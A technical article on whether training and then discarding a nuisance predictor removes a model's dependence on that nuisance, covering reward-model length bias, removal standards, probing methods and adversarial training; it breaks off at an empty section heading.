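# Does Training a Nuisance Predictor and Then Discarding It Remove Dependence?

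## The train-then-discard pattern and what removal can mean

Most machine-learning training sets contain some correlations that their users would rather a model did not learn. A nuisance variable, or nuisance (A) for short, is a property of the input that a model's output should not depend on, even if it helps predict the right answer in the training data. For example, response length is a nuisance for a model that grades answers by quality, and an applicant's gender is a nuisance for a model that screens job applications. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have proposed many remedies that train an extra component to predict or absorb the nuisance, then discard that component before the model is put to use.

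Training affects the part of the model that is kept, as well as the extra component that is discarded. The design suggests a simpler account that leaves out this effect, in which the nuisance goes into the extra component and is removed with it.

### A reward model with two heads

Reward models are an example. Many chatbot developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these judgements so that it gives any response a numerical score, the reward r. They then train the language model, now called the policy, to write responses that score highly.

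A reward model consists of a large network and a small head. The network converts the input x (a prompt together with a response) into a representation h, a long vector of internal activations. The head, usually a single linear layer, converts h into the reward by a weighted sum, r = w·h. To fit the weights, developers rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It puts the probability that a person prefers response x₁ to response x₂ at σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that the person actually made:

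loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response's reward is two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13.

Any feature that helps distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones can lower this loss, even if it is unrelated to quality. Length is one such feature. In the test data of *ODIN* (2024), a paper from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, the preferred response was the longer one in 66% of the pairs. To counter this, *ODIN* puts a quality head (r_Q = w_Q·h) and a length head (r_L = w_L·h) on the same representation, trains them together, and deletes the length head before training the policy.

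Suppose the developers apply the Bradley-Terry loss to the sum r_Q + r_L and do nothing else. The sum equals (w_Q + w_L)·h, so the loss depends on the two heads only through w_Q + w_L. Let w be the best weights for an ordinary model with one head. Setting w_Q = w_L = w/2 achieves the same loss. If the developers then delete the length head, the remaining head gives every response half the ordinary model's reward. It therefore ranks every pair of responses as the ordinary model does, and the preference for length is fully intact.

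Deleting a component does not change the part that the developers keep, so the quality head's weights and the entries of h stay the same. The deletion removes any preference for length in r_L from the total score, but training had already determined how that preference was divided between r_L and r_Q. Removing it from the kept part requires acting on that part, through either a constraint during training or an edit afterwards. This is why ODIN adds penalties to the loss, including one on the correlation between r_Q and length.

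### Four families of methods

The same pattern appears well beyond reward models. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) uses adversarial training. It trains a classifier to predict from h which of two sources an image comes from, updates the network so that this classifier fails, and drops the classifier after training. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark et al., 2019) uses a product of experts. It trains a bias-only model to predict the task label Y from the nuisance alone, trains a main model in combination with it, and keeps only the main model at test time. *Domain Separation Networks* (Bousmalis et al., 2016) uses orthogonality constraints. It trains a shared encoder alongside "private" encoders for what is specific to each image source, penalises overlap between the shared and private representations, and makes the final prediction without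 the private encoders. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) applies concept erasure to a finished representation. It trains linear classifiers to predict the unwanted attribute from h, projects out of h the directions they use, and discards the classifiers.

Depending on the method, a reversed gradient, an altered loss, a geometric penalty or a projection acts on the kept part. A method can also act on the wrong part. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits h into two latent vectors and computes the reward from only one of them. Its adversary removes information about the reward from the other vector, which the reward head never uses. A general penalty limits the information in the kept vector but does not single out length.

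### Five standards of removal

Whether such a method succeeds depends on what counts as removal, and the literature uses at least five standards. The most lenient requires only zero correlation between the score and the nuisance, Cov(r, A) = 0. A score can meet this standard and still be completely determined by the nuisance. For example, suppose the nuisance is response length L, measured from the average, which takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability. Let the score be r = L², so that responses of average length get 0 and shorter or longer ones get 1. The average of L is 0, and the average of L·r = L³ is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0, so the covariance is zero.

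Some tests that look for L in the score also fail on this example. When r = 0, L is 0, and when r = 1, L is −1 or 1 with equal probability, so L averages 0 in both cases. The best estimate of L under squared error is therefore 0 whatever the score, and even a very flexible regression can't detect the dependence. A classifier that uses the score to sort responses into three length classes can detect it, because it gets two thirds of them right, compared with one third for guessing without the score.

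Linear guardedness is a stricter standard and applies to the whole vector h. It requires that no linear predictor of A from h achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on concept erasure, proves that for a categorical A, linear guardedness holds exactly when the mean of h is the same in every group, or equivalently when every component of h has zero covariance with every group indicator. Jensen's inequality shows why equal means are sufficient. Under a convex loss, a linear predictor does at least as badly on the real data as it would if each example were replaced by its group's mean, and if those means are all equal, it can't do better than a constant. The result depends on how the analyst codes the nuisance. The squared-length score fails this test when length is coded as three categories, because its group means are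 1, 0 and 1, but it passes the corresponding test of zero covariance when length is coded as a single number.

Marginal independence is stricter still, because it requires h to have the same distribution, not just the same mean, for every value of A. Equal distributions have equal means (where means exist), so marginal independence implies linear guardedness. Linear guardedness is equivalent to zero covariance between the group indicators and the linear score w·h for every choice of weights w. Zero covariance for only the score a model uses is weaker, because other directions in h may still carry the nuisance. Linear guardedness does not imply marginal independence. Suppose h is a single number that equals 0 for every short response and is −1 or 1 with equal probability for every long one. Both groups have mean 0, so h is linearly guarded, but its absolute value identifies the group. He,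 Li and colleagues (2026) make the same point about real embeddings in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*: nonlinear predictors may still recover an attribute after a perfect linear erasure.

Conditional independence requires equal distributions only among examples with the same task label Y. Neither it nor marginal independence implies the other, so neither ranks higher in the ordering. A representation that contains only the correct label trivially satisfies conditional independence, but if long answers are more often correct, its distribution differs between long and short answers. Marginal independence can also hold when conditional independence fails. Suppose A and Y are independent fair coin flips and h records whether they match. Then h is a fair coin for either value of A, although h and Y together determine A exactly. When A and Y are correlated, a useful model generally cannot satisfy both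 standards.

In practice, pooled and conditional measurements can also differ when the condition is the prompt rather than the label. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tests a correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, the correction reduced the correlation across the whole pool of responses from 0.316 to 0.037. On three of four state-of-the-art reward models, however, it left a negative correlation among responses to the same prompt that was larger in magnitude than the uncorrected one. Using a reward model to pick the best of several answers to one prompt depends on the within-prompt correlation, so the near-zero pooled correlation is poor evidence of success. *One Bias After Another* (2026) likewise reports that current reward models can overcorrect and penalise verbosity. Its stated target is only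 that length should not affect the reward when the correctness of the answer stays fixed.

Counterfactual invariance is defined on single inputs rather than distributions. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call a predictor f invariant to a nuisance if f(x(a)) = f(x(a′)) for all values a and a′, where x(a) is the input as it would have been with the nuisance set to a and all else left alone. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, apply the definition to reward models, where changing only a response's length must leave its reward unchanged. In practice, they note, it is very hard to take a response of length 100 and produce its counterfactual of length 50.

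In the settings that Veitch and colleagues analyse, invariance implies a form of independence that depends on the causal structure. If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on how helpful a review is, and the nuisance and the label are correlated only because they share a hidden cause or because the nuisance affects the text, then an invariant predictor's output is marginally independent of the nuisance. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's star rating shapes what the reviewer writes, the output is independent of the nuisance only given the label. An invariant predictor may still track the star rating, so if the nuisance is film genre and ratings differ between genres, its output will differ between genres too. A correlation between the output and the nuisance therefore does not prove that invariance has failed.

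Independence does not imply invariance. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to long answers on mathematics and short answers in casual chat, and 0 to everything else. If half of the long answers and half of the short answers are on mathematics, and the rest are casual chat, then half of each group scores 1 and the score is independent of length. But changing any answer from long to short, or from short to long, flips its score. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) uses a similar construction and proves that no set of independence conditions bounds the probability that an output stays the same when the nuisance changes. Wang and colleagues accordingly describe the independence they enforce as "merely a necessary condition". Veitch and colleagues report that enforcing the right independence brought their text classifiers much closer to invariance, but the theorem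 offers no assurance that this empirical result will carry over to other datasets.

### From the representation to the output

The advantage of independence over the weaker standards is that every later computation preserves it. Suppose h is independent of A and the output r = g(h) is computed from h alone. For any set B of scores, r falls in B exactly when h is one of the vectors that g maps into B. That event has the same probability for every value of A, so r is also independent of A, however complicated g is. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, set out this result for marginal independence and its counterpart for conditional independence.

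Linear guardedness is not generally inherited in this way. In the example with h = 0 for short responses and h = −1 or 1 for long ones, accepting every response with h above 0.5 admits half of the long responses and none of the short ones. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that guarding a binary attribute against log-linear predictors does not prevent a multiclass linear classifier, trained afterwards on the guarded representation, from leaking the attribute, but the paper does derive a bound on the leak for a binary main task.

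An independent representation is sufficient for an independent output, but it is not necessary. Let h have two entries, the quality q of a response and its length L, and let the head use the weights (1, 0). The reward is q. Anyone can read L off the representation without error, while a change in L alone has no effect on the reward. (If good answers tend to be long, the reward will still correlate with length, through q.)

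Trained networks also encode properties that don't help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every main verb in the training data was in the past tense, so tense could not help. They then trained a probe, a separate classifier on the models' frozen representations, to distinguish past from present tense. It reached up to 83% accuracy, against a chance level of 50%, about the same as for models trained on both tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word embeddings.

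Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tested directly whether an image model that counts objects uses the count information in its activations. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the activations at the objects' positions with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping in activations from an image with a different count left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the same kind of swap could change the answer, although probes there recovered the count only weakly. A probe's accuracy, whether high or low, is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the output depends on what the probe finds.

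## How probes measure what a representation still holds

A probe measures how well a particular kind of classifier, trained on a particular amount of data, can recover the nuisance A from the representation h. Researchers use this measurement more than any other to check whether a method has removed A.

### The procedure

An analyst freezes the encoder so that h cannot change, runs a set of inputs through it, and stores each vector h with the input's value of A. They then train a new classifier, the probe, to predict A from h on some of these pairs and score it on pairs it has not seen. They compare that score with the scores of a constant guess and of the same probe on an encoder with random weights.

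Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, followed this procedure with BERT, a language model they trained to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first. The nuisance was word overlap, where every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. In the training data, overlap tends to go with the answer "yes". Overlapping pairs were the minority, so they sampled an equal number of other pairs, which means that always guessing the same class would be 50% accurate. A linear probe's accuracy was 88.8% on the trained model, 77.4% on BERT before this training, and 59.7% on a BERT with random weights.

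Random weights scramble an input but do not necessarily delete much of it. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that, with enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any property that varies smoothly with the input. In their simulation, two hidden variables could be recovered almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. Training made more difference in a real image model with 768-dimensional vectors, where a linear probe explained 88% of the variance in object positions when the model was pretrained and 33% when it was untrained.

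The difference in probe performance between a trained and an untrained encoder shows how much information about the nuisance training added. To measure how much is still recoverable, the probe has to be compared with a constant guess. A method that brings the probe down to the untrained level has cancelled what training added, but it has not removed the nuisance.

### What accuracy implies

A successful probe puts a floor under the mutual information I(A; h), the number of bits by which knowing h reduces uncertainty about A. Suppose A has two equally common values, so that the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. Let Â be the probe's guess and e its error rate. The probe computes Â from h, so Â can't contain more information about A than h does:

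I(A; h) ≥ I(A; Â) = 1 − H(A | Â)

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the uncertainty that remains after the guess. For a binary A it states that H(A | Â) ≤ H₂(e), where H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). Therefore

I(A; h) ≥ 1 − H₂(e)

At 63% accuracy, the error rate e is 0.37 and the binary entropy H₂(e) is 0.951, so the representation h holds at least about 0.05 bits of information about the nuisance. At the 88.8% accuracy that Mendelson and Belinkov measured, it holds at least 0.49 bits.

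The bound applies to the true error rate, which a test set only estimates. If an analyst observes 63% accuracy on 100 test examples, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 53.5%, which gives a bound of only 0.004 bits. With 10,000 examples, the lower end is about 62%, and the bound is 0.04 bits.

A probe's failure to predict the nuisance variable does not set an upper limit on how much information the representation holds about it. Setting that limit would require knowing the error rate of the best possible classifier, and a trained probe shows only that the best classifier does at least as well. If a probe has 50% accuracy on a balanced binary variable, the representation could still hold anywhere from 0 bits to the full 1 bit of information about it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more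 accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

### Probe capacity and control tasks

A stronger probe can detect more of what h holds, but its success is harder to interpret. If h preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently expressive classifier with enough data can learn any task from it, so high accuracy reveals little about how the encoder organises information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on). They then created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy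 on the control labels.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the control labels, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it could learn the arbitrary control labels nearly as well as the real ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real labels. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining probes at the time, did not reliably raise selectivity.

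*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its new type of probe appeared to have the lowest selectivity, while its other experiments indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption behind this measure that a representation holds no information about random labels, because those labels depend on the identity of the word, which most representations encode.

Low selectivity is also a poor reason to dismiss a successful probe if the question is whether a nuisance is gone. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know whether ELMo had learned grammar, and a probe that succeeds by recognising words is weak evidence of that. But if a probe recovers an author's gender by recognising words, the representation still holds that information, and later layers could recover it the same way.

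A more useful control here reproduces a shortcut the analyst already knows about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning succeed when copied into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but breaks every other link. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control. An analyst can apply the same idea to nuisances by shuffling A among examples with the same task label Y and measuring how much of the probe's accuracy remains.

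### Description length and compression

Accuracy also ignores how hard the probe had to work. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this effort by treating the probe as a means of compressing the labels. Imagine a sender who knows every label and a receiver who knows only the vectors h. In their "online code", the sender transmits a first small block of t₁ labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on that block. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, where a label with predicted probability p costs −log₂ p bits. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all n labels are through:

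L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1, given their h)

Here pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks. Compression compares this total with the cost of sending every label without a model:

compression = n log₂ K / L_online

Compression is high if the probe can learn the labels from h with a few examples, because the later blocks then take few bits to encode. It is low if the probe needs most of the data to reach the same final accuracy, and about 1 if the probe learns nothing.

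Voita and Titov's probe of ELMo's word embeddings, which ignore context, was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's control labels (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%). Code length ranked the two tasks more sensibly, at 302 kilobits for the control labels and 173 for the real ones. Accuracy ranked the tasks wrongly in eight of ten probe designs, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. Code length also separates trained from untrained encoders more clearly. In a second experiment on parts of speech, accuracy was 97.8% for the first contextual layer of the trained ELMo and 95.7% for a version with random weights above the embeddings, while the code lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

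Mendelson and Belinkov used compression to measure how extractable word overlap was. Compression was 1.4 for the random BERT, 1.9 for the pretrained one and 3.2 after ordinary training on the task. In eight versions trained with debiasing methods, it ranged from 3.6 to 4.9, although accuracy ranged only from 90.9% to 93.6%. The 1.4 is surprisingly high for a probe with 59.7% accuracy, and is close to 1/ln 2 ≈ 1.44, the value a useless probe would get if the numerator were in bits and the denominator in natural logarithms. Such a mismatch would inflate every model's figure by the same factor and leave the ranking intact, but the figures can't be converted into bits.

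### Usable information

Code length depends on the type of probe, as accuracy does. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this dependence part of the definition. Its motivating example is an opponent's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the opponent's plans but are of little use to anyone who can't decrypt them. For a class V of predictors, let H_V(A) be the lowest expected log loss that any member of V achieves without seeing h, and H_V(A | h) the lowest it achieves with h. The usable information is the difference:

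I_V(h → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | h)

If V contains every possible function, the V-information that a representation holds about the nuisance equals their mutual information, which is zero only when the two are marginally independent. If V contains only linear classifiers, linear guardedness is enough to make the V-information zero.

Usable information can increase when a network processes h further, even though ordinary mutual information can't. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use, just as decrypting a message does. Finding no usable information at one layer therefore reveals little about later layers, unless V includes everything those layers can compute. A linear probe may suit a representation that feeds a single linear head, but not one that another team will fine-tune.

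*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version as the information usable beyond what another variable already provides. When that variable is the task label Y, this version measures how much usable information h adds about the nuisance once Y is known.

### False all-clears

The most common way to miss a nuisance is to use a probe that is too weak. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, tested several erasure methods on BERT representations of surgeons' and nurses' biographies, with gender as the nuisance. Their leakage score is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so 0% is chance and 100% is perfect recovery. After erasure with LEACE, a linear probe scored below 10%, but a small neural network scored 98.05%, compared with 98.89% before any erasure.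 On three other datasets, LEACE lowered the neural network's score by 1 to 7 points. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors, so these results are consistent with it, but a reader who saw only the linear score would greatly underestimate how much information about the nuisance remained. Similarly, when an adversary falls to chance during training, a newly trained one may still recover the nuisance.

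A probe can also be weak because nobody tuned it. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists regularisation, the optimiser, early stopping, class balance and data splits among the choices that affect a probe's result. In the image experiment by Kutluozen and colleagues, choosing the penalty by cross-validation instead of fixing it in advance raised the untrained encoder's score from 33% to 66% of variance explained.

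Rare markers and small samples limit even a perfect probe. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) studies audits in which only some texts contain a demographic marker. It scores probes by AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. If a fraction α of texts carry a marker and the probe separates those texts perfectly, the best possible AUC is about 0.5 + α(2 − α)/2. For α = 0.3 that is 0.755, and under Hai and Li's assumptions no nonlinear probe can do better. By the same formula, an audit with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real signal needs markers in about 16% of texts if it has 100 test texts, and in about 5% if it has 1,000. Hai and Li argue that below such a threshold, the auditor should report that the test was underpowered, not that the model is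 unbiased.

A probe can also miss remaining dependence if it is trained on the data used to fit the eraser. LEACE makes the group means exactly equal in that data, so a logistic probe trained on it learns to make a constant guess, which scores at chance on any test set. The means will still differ slightly in new data, because a finite sample gives only an estimate of the true means. Both the probe's training data and its test data must therefore be separate from the data used to fit the eraser.

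Pooling examples across values of Y can also hide a nuisance. In the earlier coin-flip example, a probe for A would fail overall but succeed perfectly within each value of Y. Pont and Garth found a milder version of this in real data. After LEACE had brought the pooled linear score below 10%, they trained separate linear probes to predict gender among surgeons and among nurses, and these scored 95.09%.

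### False alarms

A probe can also recover a nuisance that h contains only through its correlation with the task. In Pont and Garth's test data, a biography's profession matches the stereotype for its gender 88% of the time. A probe could therefore guess the gender with 88% accuracy from a representation that contained only the profession, which would give a leakage score of about 76%. So the right baseline for checking whether h holds anything more about the nuisance is a predictor that sees only Y.

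Careless statistics can also produce false positives. If sentences built from the same template appear in both the training and the test data, a probe can score well by recognising the template, so Hai and Li keep each template on one side of the split. They also ran their pipeline on pure noise. When they treated five repeated splits of the same sample as five independent experiments, a test with a nominal 5% error rate gave false positives in 22% to 37% of cases.

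Even when a probe correctly detects A in h, that does not show that the model uses A. When Ravichander and colleagues repeated their verb-tense comparison with word embeddings trained from scratch, probes again predicted tense about as well whether or not the model's task required it. Testing whether a model uses a nuisance requires an intervention, such as amnesic probing, which removes the nuisance from h and measures how the model's predictions change.

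### An audit protocol

An audit that guards against these errors would have the following steps.

1. **Name the target.** State which standard of removal the method is meant to meet, and which vector or score the deployed system will actually use. Probe that kept part, and the final output as well.
2. **Split the data three ways.** Use one part to train the encoder or fit the eraser, a second to train and tune the probes, and a third to score them. Keep all examples that share a template or prompt in the same part.
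3. **Train several fresh probes.** Include a linear probe and neural networks of different sizes, tune each one, and repeat with different random seeds. Choose the strongest on validation data before looking at the test score.
4. **Compare with four baselines.** These are a constant guess, an untrained encoder, the same model trained without the removal method, and a predictor that sees only Y. If the probe also fails on the model without the removal method, its failure on the treated model means nothing.
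5. **Report more than accuracy.** Give compression or log loss, a confidence interval, and the lower bound on mutual information at the interval's lower end.
6. **Repeat within groups.** Train and score separate probes for each task label or, in a reward model, compare responses to the same prompt.
7. **State what a null result could have missed.** Give the smallest leak that the sample could reliably detect, and limit the conclusion to the classes of probe that were tried.
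8. **Intervene.** Change the nuisance in the input or in h, hold the rest as fixed as possible, and measure the change in the output.

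## Adversarial training against a nuisance classifier

In adversarial training, developers train the encoder that produces h to make a classifier fail at predicting the nuisance A, then discard the classifier. The classifier's gradient constrains the encoder during training, so the result depends on how well the classifier predicted A at each step.

### The algorithm

The encoder, with parameters θ_f, turns the input x into h. A task head (θ_y) predicts the label Y from h, and the adversary (θ_d) predicts A from h. If L_task and L_adv are the two prediction losses, training looks for a solution to

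min over θ_f, θ_y, max over θ_d: L_task(θ_f, θ_y) − λ L_adv(θ_f, θ_d)

The adversary's loss has a minus sign, so the adversary maximises this expression by predicting A as well as it can, and the encoder minimises it partly by making those predictions worse. The weight λ sets how much task accuracy the encoder will give up to do so. With learning rate μ, each training step makes three updates:

θ_y ← θ_y − μ ∂L_task/∂θ_y

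θ_d ← θ_d − μ ∂L_adv/∂θ_d

θ_f ← θ_f − μ (∂L_task/∂θ_f − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ_f)

The task head and the adversary are trained by ordinary gradient descent, but the adversary's gradient is reversed in the encoder's update. Ganin and Lempitsky did this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes h forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back, so standard software can make all three updates in one pass. They raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 because an untrained adversary's gradients are mostly noise.

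Suppose h is a single number, A is 1 for long responses and 0 for short ones, and the adversary predicts "long" with probability σ(2h). If that probability is 0.9 for a long response, the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to h is 2 × (0.9 − 1) = −0.2. Ordinary gradient descent would raise h and make the response easier to recognise as long, while the reversed gradient lowers h. For short responses the reversed gradient raises h, so the two groups move towards each other. If h had a second entry that the adversary gave zero weight, the gradient for that entry would be zero, and the reversed gradient would not push the encoder to remove information about length from it.

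### From domain adaptation to fairness

Ganin and Lempitsky wanted a classifier trained on labelled images from one source to work on unlabelled images from another, which is called domain adaptation. In one experiment, the labelled images were handwritten digits and the unlabelled ones were the same kind of digits blended into colour photographs. Accuracy on the blended digits was 57.5% without the adversary and 81.5% with it, compared with 98.9% for a model trained on labelled blended digits. The method failed to adapt a model from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. They judged the method by its accuracy on the new images, which can improve a great deal even if an image's source can still be predicted from h.

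Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, applied the idea to fairness, where any nuisance information left in the representation h matters in itself. One of their tasks was to predict from US census records (the Adult dataset) whether a person earns over $50,000, with gender as the nuisance. An encoder can defeat any adversary by giving every input the same h, so their loss also rewards accurate task predictions and, optionally, the ability to reconstruct x from h. They alternated between updating the adversary and updating the rest of the model, and called it unrealistic to expect the adversary to reach its global optimum between the encoder's updates. They also wrote that the encoder gets weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor.

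In *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell moved the adversary from h to the model's output. Training against an adversary that receives only the output pushes the output towards marginal independence from A. If the adversary also receives the true label, training pushes the output towards independence from A conditional on that label. They also removed the task gradient's component along the adversary's gradient, because a step that improves the task could otherwise help the adversary.

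Their toy example shows that a model's prediction can be independent of the nuisance while the rest of the model is not. The inputs are the nuisance r, which is 0 or 1, and a noisy measurement u whose average equals r. Ordinary training gives the prediction σ(0.7u + 0.7r), and adversarial training gives roughly σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6). The difference u − r has the same distribution for both values of r, so the new prediction is independent of r. But the model uses r to cancel r's effect on u, and the vector from which it computes its output still contains r exactly.

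### Why a chance-level adversary is weak evidence

Developers often watch the adversary's accuracy during training and take a fall to chance as a sign that A has gone. To see what such a fall implies, let q(A | h) be the probability that the adversary assigns to the true value of A, and p(A | h) the actual probability given h. The adversary's expected cross-entropy is

L_adv = E[−log q(A | h)] = H(A | h) + E[KL(p(A | h) ‖ q(A | h))]

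The last term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the correct ones. It is zero if they are exactly right and positive otherwise, so L_adv is at least H(A | h). Subtracting both sides from H(A) gives

H(A) − L_adv = I(A; h) − E[KL(p ‖ q)] ≤ I(A; h)

The quantity on the left is therefore only a lower bound on the mutual information between A and h. The encoder lowers this bound by raising L_adv. It can do this by removing information about A or by rearranging that information so that the adversary's probabilities become less accurate, and the training loss rewards both equally.

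For a balanced binary nuisance, H(A) is 1 bit, but an adversary loss of 1 bit does not prove that h is independent of A. In the earlier example, where h is 0 for short responses and −1 or 1 for long ones, the best linear adversary has a loss of 1 bit even though h determines A.

Accuracy is an even worse measure of leakage than loss. Suppose half the responses are long, and an adversary gives "long" a probability of 0.9 for every long response and 0.6 for every short one. Its top prediction is always "long", so its accuracy is 50%, but its average loss is 0.74 bits, which proves that h contains at least 0.26 bits about length. Accuracy well below 50% is also evidence of leakage, because reversing the adversary's predictions would give accuracy well above 50%.

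The encoder is trained to make the adversary fail, so we would expect the adversary to fail whether or not the encoder had removed the nuisance information. A fresh probe's failure is somewhat better evidence of removal, because the encoder was not trained against that probe.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if the adversary achieves the lowest possible cross-entropy, and that loss equals H(A), then the vector it sees is independent of A. The divergence term is then zero, and the lower bound equals the mutual information. If the adversary is only the best within a restricted class, the conclusion is weaker. For example, an optimal least-squares adversary that performs at chance rules out only a linear relationship. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that convergence is hard to guarantee, and that their convergence argument assumes convexity, which does not hold for most neural networks.

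### The moving target

An adversary can fall short of the optimum because it is too small to represent the best predictor. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) warns that a strong adversary may still uncover some of the unwanted bias after the encoder has been trained against a weak one. An adversary with enough capacity can also fall short, because the encoder changes while the adversary learns.

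A small model makes this visible. Let the encoder output h = s for long responses and h = −s for short ones, where s is trainable, and let the adversary put the probability of "long" at σ(uh). Its loss is −log σ(us) for both groups. Write k = 1 − σ(us) for the probability it gives to the wrong answer. With λ = 1 and no task loss, one simultaneous update is

u ← u + μks

s ← s − μku

Squaring and adding shows that u² + s² grows by a factor of 1 + μ²k² at each step. The pair (u, s) circles the origin and slowly spirals outwards, away from the solution at s = 0, where h would contain no information about length. The adversary learns that positive values mean "long", the encoder flips the sign, and the adversary must learn the opposite rule. Each time u passes through zero, the adversary performs at chance while h still separates the groups perfectly, so a fresh classifier of the same form, trained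 on the frozen encoder, would make no errors.

Real models have a task loss and many more parameters, so they do not necessarily circle in this way, but developers still use several remedies for the same instability. *Dampening and Stacking* adds a dampening term to steady the interaction between encoder and adversary. Edwards and Storkey tried pausing the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above 90% and the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below 60%, and this sometimes helped. Others update the adversary several times for each encoder update. This takes more computation and brings the adversary closer to its optimum, but does not guarantee that it gets there.

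### Minimising an upper bound

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, avoid the adversary by penalising an upper bound on the mutual information. Their encoder adds random noise, and h depends on A only through x. It follows that

I(A; h) = I(x; h) − I(x; h | A) = I(x; h) − H(x | A) + H(x | h, A)

They then train a decoder to reconstruct x from h and A together. By the argument used above for the adversary, the decoder's cross-entropy is at least H(x | h, A), so

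I(A; h) ≤ I(x; h) − H(x | A) + E[−log p(x | h, A)]

where p is now the probability that the decoder assigns to the true input. A poor decoder makes this bound too high, whereas a poor adversary makes the other bound too low. Training can therefore no longer reduce the penalty by making the auxiliary network worse. The penalty discourages h from carrying information about x in general, but makes an exception for whatever the decoder needs. Since the decoder receives A separately, it doesn't need h to supply A.

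The term H(x | A) depends only on the data, so it doesn't affect training. But its value is usually unknown, so developers can lower the bound without knowing how close the bound is to zero. On the Adult data, Moyer and colleagues trained new classifiers to recover gender from learned representations. The classifiers were 88.8% accurate on representations from an earlier adversarial method and 77.6% accurate on those from their own method, with income predictions of similar accuracy (83.1% and 84.2%). Always guessing the majority gender would be 67.5% accurate, so their method reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it.

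The adversary trained alongside the encoder had predicted gender poorly in the same experiment, but the fresh classifier predicted it easily. Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the much lower leakage that the adversarial method's developers had reported, and say they may have accidentally built a stronger attacker. They also accept that adversarial training could match their method if the adversary were optimal, and that it may be easier in some cases.

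For some encoders, the limit can instead be calculated in terms of accuracy. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* reports a test on Adult with one such encoder, for which no classifier of A from h could exceed a calculated balanced accuracy of 0.55. The adversary also scored 0.55. Here its score was informative, because the limit showed that no other classifier could do much better.

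### Elazar and Goldberg's attackers

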